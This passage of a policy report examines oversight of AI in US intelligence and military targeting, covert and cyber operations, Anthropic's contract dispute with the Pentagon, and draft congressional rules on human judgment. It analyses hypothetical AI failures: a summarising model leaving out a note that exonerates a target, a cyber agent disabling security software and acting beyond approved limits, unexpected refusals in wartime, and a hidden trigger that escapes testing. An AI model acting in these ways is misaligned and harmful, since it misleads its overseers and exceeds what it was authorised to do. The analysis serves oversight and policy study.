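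Officials enforce these standards mostly after publication. Agencies evaluate their finished reports, ODNI reviews selected subjects, and an independent ombudsman hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. Those reviews can improve later reports, but they are unlikely to catch a mistake before a commander acts on it.

### Directive 505 and the ethics principles

Avril Haines, President Biden's director of national intelligence, signed Intelligence Community Directive 505 on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office. *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires each agency to appoint a chief AI officer, enter its models in a registry, test them and audit them periodically. Staff remain "responsible and accountable" for analysis and decisions that draw on AI, and must "be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace" AI findings when appropriate.

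That last provision enables analysts to check but doesn't clearly require them to, so an analyst who releases a summary without opening the intercepts behind it may not have broken the rule. Her accountability gives her a reason to look, but probably a weak one if she has 40 summaries to release that day and mistakes rarely come to light.

Directive 505 also requires agencies to tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive, which is a broader requirement than the rescinded White House rule. But an agency may omit the notice for operational or security reasons or to protect its sources and methods, and such reasons are common in intelligence on people the United States may attack. The directive doesn't define "substantially influenced", so one officer might apply the term whenever a model chose which intercepts to include,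 while another might apply it only when the model wrote the sentences.

The duty to notify doesn't apply to free public AI tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. According to Federal News Network, ODNI partly covered such tools in a December 2024 standard for citing open-source and commercial information, including AI-powered services.

In 2020, ODNI released a set of ethical principles for AI and a longer framework for applying them, according to FedScoop's *ODNI issues guiding principles for ethical artificial intelligence*. ODNI's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* are meant to guide staff on whether and how to use AI. They call for lawful, transparent, objective and secure use, and for human judgment to temper the technology's output, especially when an action could deprive people of their civil liberties.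 An analyst with an AI-drafted report would therefore have to exercise her own judgment, but the principles don't specify which facts she must verify. Directive 505 later gave the principles more force by making adherence to ODNI's ethical guidance part of the minimum safeguards for privacy and civil liberties.

### Labelling what no person has touched

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and maps, labels machine-made intelligence in more detail than a general watermark would. In June 2025 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described a template that the agency puts around intelligence that no person has worked on. The template carries the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. It also shows whether a machine analysed the image, sent out the product, or both. Software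 fills in these details automatically.

Whitworth wanted commanders, the secretary of defense and the President to know what they were looking at so that they could ask further questions. The distinction between analysis and distribution is useful because readers have much less reason to doubt a report that a person wrote and a machine only sent out. But Whitworth did not mention an error rate, and the agency would not release the template, so it is unclear whether readers learn how often the model is wrong. He also said that for targeting and warning, a person "may" need to double-check the model, which is weaker than requiring a check.

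Directive 203 is also hard to apply to a fully automatic product, because its duties fall on analysts. If NGA classed the product as data rather than as an "analytic product", the standards on uncertainty and alternatives might not apply. SpaceNews reports that the agency has started a pilot scheme to accredit its AI models. Accreditation can show that a model is generally good at finding trucks, but not whether a particular identification is correct.

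Analysis written partly by a person and partly by AI is harder to label. The CIA plans to give its staff "AI coworkers" that help draft and edit their judgments (Collins, 2026, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*). An analyst may rewrite half of a model's draft, keep its choice of evidence and regard the result as her own. The CIA's leaders want to adopt these tools quickly. Its director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency couldn't wait for a risk-free approach because none exists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*).

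### Whether Directive 505 still applies

Directive 505 probably remains in force, though part of it now refers to rules that no longer exist. ODNI still listed it after Trump signed NSPM-11, and the Federation of American Scientists, which marks withdrawn directives in its list, had not marked this one. These lists are weak evidence, however, because the intelligence agencies' web page for the *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* also continued to list the 2024 White House framework after Trump had rescinded it.

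The directive's legal basis is better evidence that it remains in force. Haines issued it under the National Security Act, Executive Order 12333 and an intelligence law for fiscal 2023, and NSPM-11 repealed none of these. Trump's officials also amended the directive in 2025 to reflect the end of federal diversity programmes, but did not change its AI rules. Some of the directive's contents are also required by statute. A law summarised in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m* requires chief AI officers throughout the intelligence agencies and standards for testing AI according to risk.

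It is unclear whether the agencies' risk-management rules still apply. Directive 505 orders the agencies to adopt, at a minimum, the prohibitions and safeguards of the 2024 White House framework. Those rules may still bind the agencies if the directive incorporated them. But Trump rescinded "associated guidance" along with Memorandum 25, which could mean that there is no longer a framework to adopt. The policy updates that the White House ordered may settle the question.

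Any rewrite of the agencies' AI rules will probably favour speed. *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (Defense One, 2026) reports that in March 2026 ODNI was already developing a policy framework to speed up AI adoption. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took on the White House's AI portfolio in October. The official responsible for the agencies' AI rules therefore also leads wider discussions on technology and the economy.

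### A waiver for prohibited uses

Directive 505 allows agencies to waive the minimum safeguards if they report the waiver to the intelligence community's chief AI officer within three days. The Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer has a much broader power under a revised directive that took effect in September 2026, and may waive any requirement, "including prohibited uses of AI at DHS", MeriTalk reports. The directive covers the department's intelligence units, and its prohibitions include improper mass surveillance and relying solely on AI to justify an arrest or search.

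The Homeland Security officer must consult relevant officials, record the reasons and stay within the law and government-wide policy. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that a waiver needs no independent review, notice to Congress or the public, or expiry date. Trump removed some of the government-wide policy that would have limited the officer when he rescinded the 2024 White House framework, whose prohibitions no agency could waive.

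### Covert action

Federal law sets a stricter procedure for covert action, which is activity meant to influence events abroad while hiding the government's role. The President must sign a written finding that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must name the agencies involved, and it can't approve an operation retroactively or authorise anything that would violate the Constitution or a statute. In an emergency the President may give the order before signing a finding, but someone must record the order at the time, and he must sign the finding within 48 hours.

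The president must normally inform the intelligence committees before a covert action starts. In extraordinary circumstances, he may tell only eight members of Congress, the leaders of both parties in each chamber and on each intelligence committee. If he gives no advance notice, he must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. Congress can object or cut off money, but it does not vote on the finding that authorizes the operation.

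A finding makes the President responsible for the operation, but not for each target. Suppose he authorises the CIA to pursue an armed group, and two years later the agency begins using a model to rank the group's members for attack. The finding would still name the same group and agency. The President must notify the committees of a "significant change" to a covert action, but the law doesn't specify whether new software counts. If he decided it didn't, the committees might approve the programme's budget without knowing how the agency chose whom to kill. Directive 3000.09 wouldn't cover the model's use, since it doesn't apply to the CIA.

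The armed forces can also act secretly without a finding, because the law exempts "traditional military activities". Outsiders often can't tell whether an operation falls under this exemption. *Is the U.S. Conducting Air Strikes Against Al Qaeda in Yemen?* (Sterman, 2026) discusses reports of renewed American drone strikes that officials have denied. If the reports are right, the public can't tell whether a general approved the strikes as military operations or the CIA carried them out under a finding.

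### Who approves drone strikes

Since 2013, presidents have also had policies for strikes outside the places where they consider American forces to be at war. A president can replace these policies at any time.

| Policy | Who approves a strike | Protection for civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2013 | Senior officials if they all agree, otherwise the President | Near certainty that no civilian will be hurt |
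| Trump, 2017 | Agency and military leaders, under plans the President has approved for each country | Near certainty by default, with exceptions allowed |
| Biden, 2022 | The President, in most cases | Near certainty |
| Trump, 2025 | The 2017 rules again, with more freedom for senior officers | The 2017 rules again |

Barack Obama also wanted the armed forces to carry out more of the strikes. The Stimson Center's *New US Drone Policy* describes a division of labour in which the CIA identified suspects and the military attacked them, although the CIA itself carried out many strikes in Pakistan. This division separates the people who know the intelligence best from those who decide whether to act on it.

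Trump's 2017 policy moved decisions on strikes to lower-level officials. The ACLU's *Trump’s Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents’ Unchecked License to Kill* criticised it for giving agency heads the main responsibility for proposing and taking action, and for letting the President loosen the rules quickly on request. Biden's policy required the President's permission to attack suspected militants outside Iraq and Syria, according to Kokotakis (2023).

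Trump restored his earlier policy on 30 January 2025, according to the White House's legally required annual report, *Use of Military Force and Related National Security Operations* (2026). The following month, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth signed a directive that eased limits on air strikes and raids and widened the range of people forces could target, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. Senior officers could now strike without White House approval if the targets were already officially designated as terrorists, according to an official cited in Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025). The official said commanders had found the earlier approval process too slow for targets that might soon move.

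That is a real drawback, but even a designation that names an organisation and its leader doesn't settle the hardest part of the decision, which is whether he is the man in a particular house. Intelligence officers have to judge that, increasingly with AI, and fewer officials outside the military now see their work before a strike.

No public report shows that Trump replaced the approval rules again in 2026, but he has broadened the kinds of enemy they may cover. In *The future of US counterterrorism* (Bogan, Plitsas and colleagues, 2026), Bogan writes that the strategy Trump released in May formalises an existing effort to use counterterrorism powers and methods against drug cartels. A model trained to recognise militants from their phone calls and movements might perform badly on smugglers, and none of these policies requires anyone to retest it before using it on them.

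### Approving a cyberattack

Offensive cyber operations disrupt, damage or take control of an opponent's computers. Because Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber weapons, senior officials don't have to review how much autonomy the software has. Approval depends instead on who runs the operation and what it may do.

A 2012 directive from Obama required the President's approval for cyber operations likely to have significant consequences. Trump replaced it in 2018 with a classified memorandum, NSPM-13, that allows the President to delegate authority for defined missions to the secretary of defense, who can pass it to US Cyber Command. Biden reportedly kept the memorandum with some changes. Also in 2018, Congress classed secret military cyber operations as traditional military activities, so they don't need the presidential finding required for covert action. The secretary must notify the armed services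 committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation.

A covert CIA cyberattack needs a presidential finding, but one finding can cover many attacks. Yahoo News reported in 2020 that a finding Trump signed in 2018 let the CIA carry out several kinds of cyber operation without seeking White House approval for each one. According to Collins, the CIA has since moved its offensive cyber work out of its former digital directorate. That move doesn't by itself change who must approve an operation.

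These procedures work best when planners can describe an operation in advance. Stuxnet, malicious software that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010 with no operator at the moment of attack. It spread to about 100,000 computers, but its developers had specified the exact conditions under which it would cause damage, so a lawyer could have reviewed them beforehand. An AI agent, by contrast, may receive only a goal, such as disabling the server that links a group of air-defence radars, and choose its steps as it goes.

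If the agent takes a step every five seconds, it takes 720 steps an hour, and an officer who spent 30 seconds on each would need six hours to approve them. He would more likely watch a summary and intervene if something looked wrong, which would put him on the loop. If the agent then found the server blocked but discovered a route through an internet provider in a neutral country, using that route might require consulting the State Department or even getting the President's permission. The agent could be inside the provider's network before the officer had finished reading the alert.

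Requiring the agent to stop whenever it met something unexpected would be safer, but defenders might notice it while it waited, and the United States could lose access that took months to gain. A better approach would be for the officer to approve in advance the networks the agent may enter, the effects it may cause and the time at which it must shut down, and to require it to stop only when it reached one of those limits. Directive 3000.09 takes a similar approach to physical weapons by limiting how long and where they operate. Networks have less reliable boundaries, though, because a rented server that carries military traffic at noon may hold a clinic's records by evening.

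Spying complicates approval further because it often starts with the same break-in as an attack. An agency may have permission to enter a network and collect intelligence, but not to damage anything. A human operator usually knows when an action is about to cause damage. An AI agent told to copy files quietly might disable a security program to avoid detection and thereby crash a control system. The agency would then have caused damage that nobody had approved, and the targeted country might take it for the start of a war.

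### From a model's report to a strike

Suppose the United States is looking for the leader of a designated terrorist group in a country where it isn't at war. An intelligence agency's language model summarises 300 intercepted calls. Six of them seem to place the leader at a farmhouse, and the model drafts a report that he is very likely there, with a probability of 85 percent. The translator of one of the six calls had noted that two men in the district share the leader's name, but the model left this out of the report.

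An analyst finds the draft clear and well sourced, so she releases it with a label disclosing AI's role. Military staff open a target folder, and the vetting team confirms that the report supports the identification. A drone watches the farmhouse for six hours and films a man with armed guards. They would expect the leader to have guards, but the other man, a cattle trader, also hires them to protect against thieves. A senior officer approves the strike that evening without consulting the White House.

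| Step | Main rules | Must anyone check the model's work? |
|---|---|---|
| The agency intercepts the calls | Executive Order 12333 | The model has done nothing yet |
| The model drafts the report | Directive 505 | Staff must test and audit the model, but not check every summary |
| The analyst releases it | Directives 203, 206 and 505 | She must describe the sources properly, but no rule expressly tells her to reread the calls |
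| The command receives it | Directive 505 | No, though the agency must disclose AI's role unless an exception applies |
| Staff vet the target | Joint targeting doctrine | They must check the evidence, but may rely on the agency's report |
| The officer approves the strike | The President's strike policy and the law of war | He must take feasible steps to verify the target, but has no specific duty to examine the model's work |
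| The crew fires | Rules of engagement, and Directive 3000.09 if the weapon has some autonomy | No |

Neither the analyst nor the officer has to compare the summary with the calls. The analyst may assume that the military will test her report against other evidence, and the military may assume that the agency has already checked it. Daniel Suitor, an engineer at a company that sells AI to intelligence agencies, describes the same weakness in ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle* (2026). He argues that the analyst who feeds material to a model knows what was left out, but the reviewer doesn't. In the farmhouse case, the analyst doesn't know either, because the model left the material out.

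The label might prompt the officer to ask questions, but he may not have clearance to read the calls. The label may also get lost when his staff copy the farmhouse's location into the target folder. Directive 505 requires agencies to keep AI output traceable to its inputs as far as practicable, but it doesn't bind a combatant command. Some military users don't receive a report that an analyst has read, because the computer-vision side of Maven, which NGA has run since 2023, feeds detections directly into military work, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*.

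A careful officer could still have found a reason to wait. If there was a 15 percent chance that the man was someone else, the strike had roughly a 15 percent chance of killing a civilian. Directive 203 equates "nearly certain" with 95 to 99 percent, so on that scale the report alone couldn't make him nearly certain that no civilian would die. The drone footage should barely have changed the odds, because both men had guards. But the officer didn't know about the second man, so the footage seemed to make up the difference, and the law of war would judge him on the information reasonably available to him at the time.

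A narrow rule could fix much of this by requiring an analyst to open the original sources whenever a report identifies a person or building that forces may attack, and to record that she did so. Reviewing the six calls at five minutes each would have taken the analyst half an hour, while the drone was still watching the house, and she would have found the translator's note.

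## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on use

A company that sells AI to the armed forces can write limits on its use into the contract. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, had such limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When it refused to drop them in February 2026, the government tried to bar it from all federal and military work. Anthropic sued in two courts, won in one and lost in the other.

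### The contract and its two limits

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out most of the agreed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024 and later got special models, called Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

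Anthropic's terms were looser for military users than for commercial customers. By January 2026 military users could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but their terms had always ruled out "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". While both limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. It did not treat the limits as a security problem at the time.

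The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform that gives Pentagon staff access to AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then spent three months exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

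Amodei had a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows things that "existing law was not written to address". Better software could eventually resolve his objection to autonomous weapons but would worsen the surveillance problem.

### The January strategy

Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy on 9 January 2026. His memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Hegseth also called for the newest models to reach troops within 30 days of public release, and he told staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is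 how well a model follows human intentions.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that this memo "apparently removed" the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The memo's public text doesn't support that claim, because it never mentions human judgment or Directive 3000.09, which contains the requirement, and leaving a directive out of a memo doesn't repeal it. President Trump's order in June to update the directive also implies that it was still in force. The memo's classified annex might contain more, but the secretary must notify Congress of any change to the directive.

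Human Rights Watch could have made a stronger case by citing two other orders in the memo. One requires the chief digital and AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the new strategy. The other requires Michael to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive "non-statutory requirements". The human-judgment standard is non-statutory, since it exists only in Pentagon policy. The directive lets the deputy secretary waive the senior review but gives nobody an express power to waive the standard. Read literally, the memo would let the board waive it. Michael is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. The memo's examples of barriers are more mundane, such as data sharing, testing, certification and hiring, so the board's power may not reach that far.

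### The break of 27 February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a company from sensitive contracts. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the threats were contradictory, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

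Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and others had up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He ordered the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any with Anthropic. The war with Iran began the following day, when Claude was still part of Maven.

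The formal designation came on 3 March and was based on a four-page memo by Michael, who called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### OpenAI's agreement

Hegseth quickly signed a deal with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use", according to Human Rights Watch. OpenAI and the Pentagon also reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed this layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published and the District Court quoted. He was not a neutral judge, because his company had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI.

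A safety layer usually means software that screens what users ask or what the model answers. It could restrain the Pentagon more than a contract term, because it can block requests that a contract can only forbid. But that depends on who runs the filter and who can switch it off. If the filter blocked something the Pentagon's lawyers considered lawful, the Pentagon could also argue that a promise to allow any lawful use required OpenAI to change the filter.

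### How a contract limit works

Anthropic restricts commercial users in three ways, most of which were much weaker for the military. It trains Claude to decline some requests. It also monitors commercial use and can sometimes intervene, but the monitoring in Claude Gov can't block anything and only records a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic can't see. The third restriction is its usage policy, which the District Court described as "a purely contractual limit" in military work because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

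Suppose an officer violates the contract by connecting Claude Gov to armed drones and letting it pick their targets without anyone's approval. Claude might refuse, but it might not recognise what it was doing if other software gave it one small task at a time, such as ranking a list of vehicles by size. The risk scores might rise, but only the government could read them. Anthropic would probably find out only if somebody told it.

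Even then, the company couldn't change or shut down a model already running on military systems. It could claim breach of contract or refuse to supply the next version. Refusing to supply the next version gives a supplier some power, because the Pentagon wants new models within a month of release, but that pressure works over months and wouldn't stop an operation in progress.

The limit therefore depended mostly on Pentagon staff keeping a promise, which is much weaker than a veto. The contract still helps, because lawyers reviewing a project can cite it and a cautious officer can point to it when refusing an order to build the system.

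Michael's best evidence for a veto was a December 2025 meeting in which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. If he is right, that was a bad proposal, because a crew under missile attack can't wait for a company's approval. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to another supplier. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use, and there was no evidence that the company had tried to stop it.

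NSPM-11 requires that no supplier be able to disable a deployed system. This addresses the fear of a supplier veto, but it changes little for Claude Gov, which Anthropic already couldn't access. The rule matters more for a model that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can easily cut off a customer.

The memorandum's rule on ending contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies may affect contract limits on use more. Insisting on a limit before signing isn't obviously a violation, but a supplier that does a lot of business with the government may not want to risk having it treated as one.

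### Two statutes, two results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different statutes, which is why the company had to sue in two courts.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| What counts as a risk | Covert sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation of a product, even with good motives |
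| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The designation did not violate Anthropic's rights |
| Effect | Blocks this designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work |

Lin found that the government's case kept changing. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. After Anthropic explained that it had no access to deployed models, the government's lawyers argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. Lin saw no evidence for that fear and concluded that the real motive was to make an example of a critic. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the government also told her that a contractor could still use Claude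 under a general licence to write software for a national security system. That position seems inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. It had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, but it gave no explanation. Its regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

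Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Lawfare likewise argued that the government could have dropped Anthropic by ordinary means and did not need extraordinary powers.

The appeals court deferred more to the Pentagon from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, because it did not want to manage the Pentagon's access to AI during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. The majority accepted that the company might have "noble intentions", according to an Associated Press report carried in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply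 chain risk*, but held that the statute was concerned with "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the separate law in her case.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her reading seems to fit a law about hidden dangers better than the majority's does, since a buyer who knows about a restriction can plan around it or buy something else. The majority would reply that a buyer may know a restriction exists without knowing when the model will apply it.

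### Could a model refuse in the middle of a war?

Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This is compatible with Lin's finding that Anthropic can't shut down a deployed model, because a refusal learned in training stays in the model. An officer waiting for an answer may not care whether the company or the model caused the failure. In a similar case in 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a commander in battle might not have time for that.

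The Pentagon's main protection is to test each model before deployment, using prompts that resemble real work. Tests catch common refusals far more reliably than rare ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would refuse 1 in 10,000 wartime requests and the Pentagon tries 5,000 similar requests. The chance that the tests reveal no refusal at all is

(1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 61 percent

With 50,000 requests, the chance falls to less than 1 percent. Larger tests would therefore be much better at detecting accidental refusals, although the 30-day target for new models leaves less time to run them. They would help much less with detecting a deliberate trap, because a developer could make it respond to a phrase that no tester would think to try.

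Both dangers also apply to other companies' models. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so OpenAI's models need the same tests. Anthropic's open refusal to drop its limits gave the Pentagon a reason to look for refusals, but a supplier that signed a contract allowing "any lawful use" could still deliver a model that refused a lawful order.

### What the courts left open

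Neither ruling is necessarily final. The government was likely to appeal against Lin's decision, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear its case, which was still pending in mid-November.

The cases were about how the government may treat a supplier, so they did not settle what the military may lawfully do with AI, including whether an autonomous weapon run by a language model would be legal and how much data about Americans the Pentagon may analyse with such a model. The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has ruled on whether it could force a company to supply a model without limits on its use.

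For now, the Pentagon can exclude a supplier for keeping openly stated restrictions in its product, and can bar other contractors from using that product in defence work. Anthropic's sales to the rest of the government are safe as long as Lin's ruling stands. A smaller company that depended on military customers might not survive the same treatment, so it would have a strong reason to accept "any lawful use" even if its engineers objected.

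### Who should decide

The Pentagon first argues that officers are accountable to elected leaders, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is accountable to the company's owners. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, a commander would need to know which company's model each program used before giving an order.

Vague terms would make this worse. The Pentagon's own definitions don't clearly settle whether drones hunting for a scattered tank formation are autonomous. A contract banning "lethal autonomous warfare" would leave the same question open and give a company a say in the answer.

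Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation. It claimed the narrower right to refuse to sell a product for work it believed the product couldn't do safely. Anthropic knows more than generals do about how Claude fails. It repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Anthropic's case is strongest where the law sets few limits. If only the Pentagon's own policy restricts a particular autonomous weapon, permitting "any lawful use" lets the Pentagon set its own limits, and a company's refusal is one of the few outside restraints.

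The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. This supports the Pentagon's claim that the dispute was about who decides, but also suggests that accepting the limits would have changed little for it in the short term. Presumably it wanted to be free to change its mind, which Anthropic wanted to prevent.

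One contract could accommodate most of what each side argues for. The company could state its limits precisely before signing and have no part in decisions during an operation, and the Pentagon could buy elsewhere if it disliked the terms. That would protect the chain of command without forcing a supplier to vouch for something it thinks is dangerous. It would not justify punishing a company for refusing, so Lin's distinction between dropping a supplier and blacklisting it seems right as policy, even if the appeals court is correct that one statute allows the Pentagon to go further.

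### If the policy changed

If a future secretary deleted the human-judgment standard from Directive 3000.09 and abolished the senior review, the effect on a contract would depend on the contract's wording.

- **"Any lawful use"** would immediately allow whatever the new policy allowed, unless a statute, the Constitution or the law of war forbade it.
- **A ban on autonomous use "where Pentagon policy requires human control"** would stay on the page but lose its effect, because the policy would no longer require any.
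- **A promise to follow the directive's 2023 text** would still bind the Pentagon until the contract ended or both sides amended it.
- **A ban on lethal autonomous warfare itself**, like Anthropic's, would also survive, since it doesn't depend on Pentagon policy.

A refusal trained into the model would survive too, at least until the Pentagon replaced that model with a newer one.

But even the firmest of these limits covers only one company's product. The Pentagon responded to Anthropic's refusal by turning to OpenAI, and it could use another company's model for a single task while keeping Claude for everything else. If five companies could supply a model for an autonomous weapon and four refused, the Pentagon could still build the weapon with the fifth company's, though it might pay more or get a worse model.

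## Congress's attempt to put human judgment into law

A statute, unlike a contract, would bind the Pentagon no matter which company supplied the AI. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put a rule on human judgment into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027. Congress passes this defence act every year, but the fiscal 2027 version had not become law by early December.

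### What a statute would change

The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 by itself, but it couldn't rewrite a statute, and it could waive one only if Congress had allowed waivers. If Congress enacted the directive's standard of appropriate levels of human judgment, Secretary Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board couldn't waive it, because the board can waive only non-statutory requirements.

The Pentagon might still disobey such a law. War on the Rocks reported in autumn 2026 that the administration had refused to follow some directions in the previous year's defence act, or had denied that Congress could limit its power. The article argues that Congress can't legally force a disobedient executive to comply and must rely on funding, oversight and impeachment. Courts can sometimes help. In Anthropic's case, a judge ruled that the Pentagon had skipped steps a statute required. But Anthropic had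 clearly lost business, and someone who merely thought the Pentagon had tested a drone badly would struggle to show a right to sue.

Withholding funds is a more dependable way for Congress to enforce its demands. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) points out that the Senate bill restricts officials' travel until they meet certain objectives. One section would withhold 15 percent of the Air Force secretary's travel money until he delivers a strategy for maintaining Minuteman III nuclear missiles. The section on autonomous weapons has no such penalty.

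### What the Pentagon must already report

Congress has so far regulated autonomous weapons mainly by requiring that it be informed about them. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes three requirements, each added by a different defence act.

| Defence act | What the Pentagon must tell the defence committees | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | Any change to Directive 3000.09, and the reasons | In a briefing within 30 days |
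| Fiscal 2025 | Approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received a waiver | Every year until the end of 2029 |
| Fiscal 2026, section 1061 | Each waiver, with the reasons, the weapon and the expected duration | In writing within 30 days |

The committees should therefore know the number of waivers that the Pentagon has kept from the public. They should also know whether the Pentagon has finished its overdue update of the directive, since a finished update would trigger a briefing even if it were never released.

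Basumallik and colleagues note that section 1061 requires the Pentagon to report how long it expects a waiver to last, but not to report again if it extends the waiver. A larger weakness is that these duties depend on a directive the Pentagon controls. If a new version abolished the senior review, there would be no waivers left to report, and Congress would get one briefing about the change. None of the three duties lets the committees block a weapon.

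The fiscal 2026 act also requires a steering committee of senior officials to report by 31 January 2027 on advanced AI, including guardrails to maintain "appropriate human decision-making". It separately requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but only those with at least 500 users a year. This threshold applies regardless of a system's purpose, so software that 30 planners use to choose the first targets of a war could escape assessment.

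### The Senate committee's text

The new proposal goes well beyond reporting. According to the Arms Control Association, it largely follows the bill that Senators Coons and Reed introduced on 8 June, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the draft act. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) reproduces the text. Section 1647 makes it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities" as far as practicable, with appropriate human oversight, so it is not an attempt to stop these weapons.

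The legislation's central phrase is *ultimate human responsibility*. This means that a commander or operator can understand the situation in which the weapon is working, supervise it and stop it from using force, and ensure that it complies with the law. But the ability to supervise and stop the weapon is required only "when appropriate given system design". This qualification sensibly allows for cases where intervention is impossible, such as a missile two seconds from impact. It also gives designers a reason to leave controls out. If engineers built a loitering munition without a radio link, the Pentagon could argue that the design made intervention inappropriate, even if the munition spent six hours searching for a target.

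The section also sets two "appropriate levels of human judgment", a term the directive leaves undefined. A weapon is Level 1 if a malfunction would pose little or no risk to human life, and Level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. The levels rank weapons by danger and affect how much testing they need, but they don't establish what an operator must know or decide before a Level 2 weapon kills someone.

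The practical requirements are more useful. "To the maximum extent practicable", each system must:

- let operators supervise it and stop its use of force at every stage, again when appropriate given its design;
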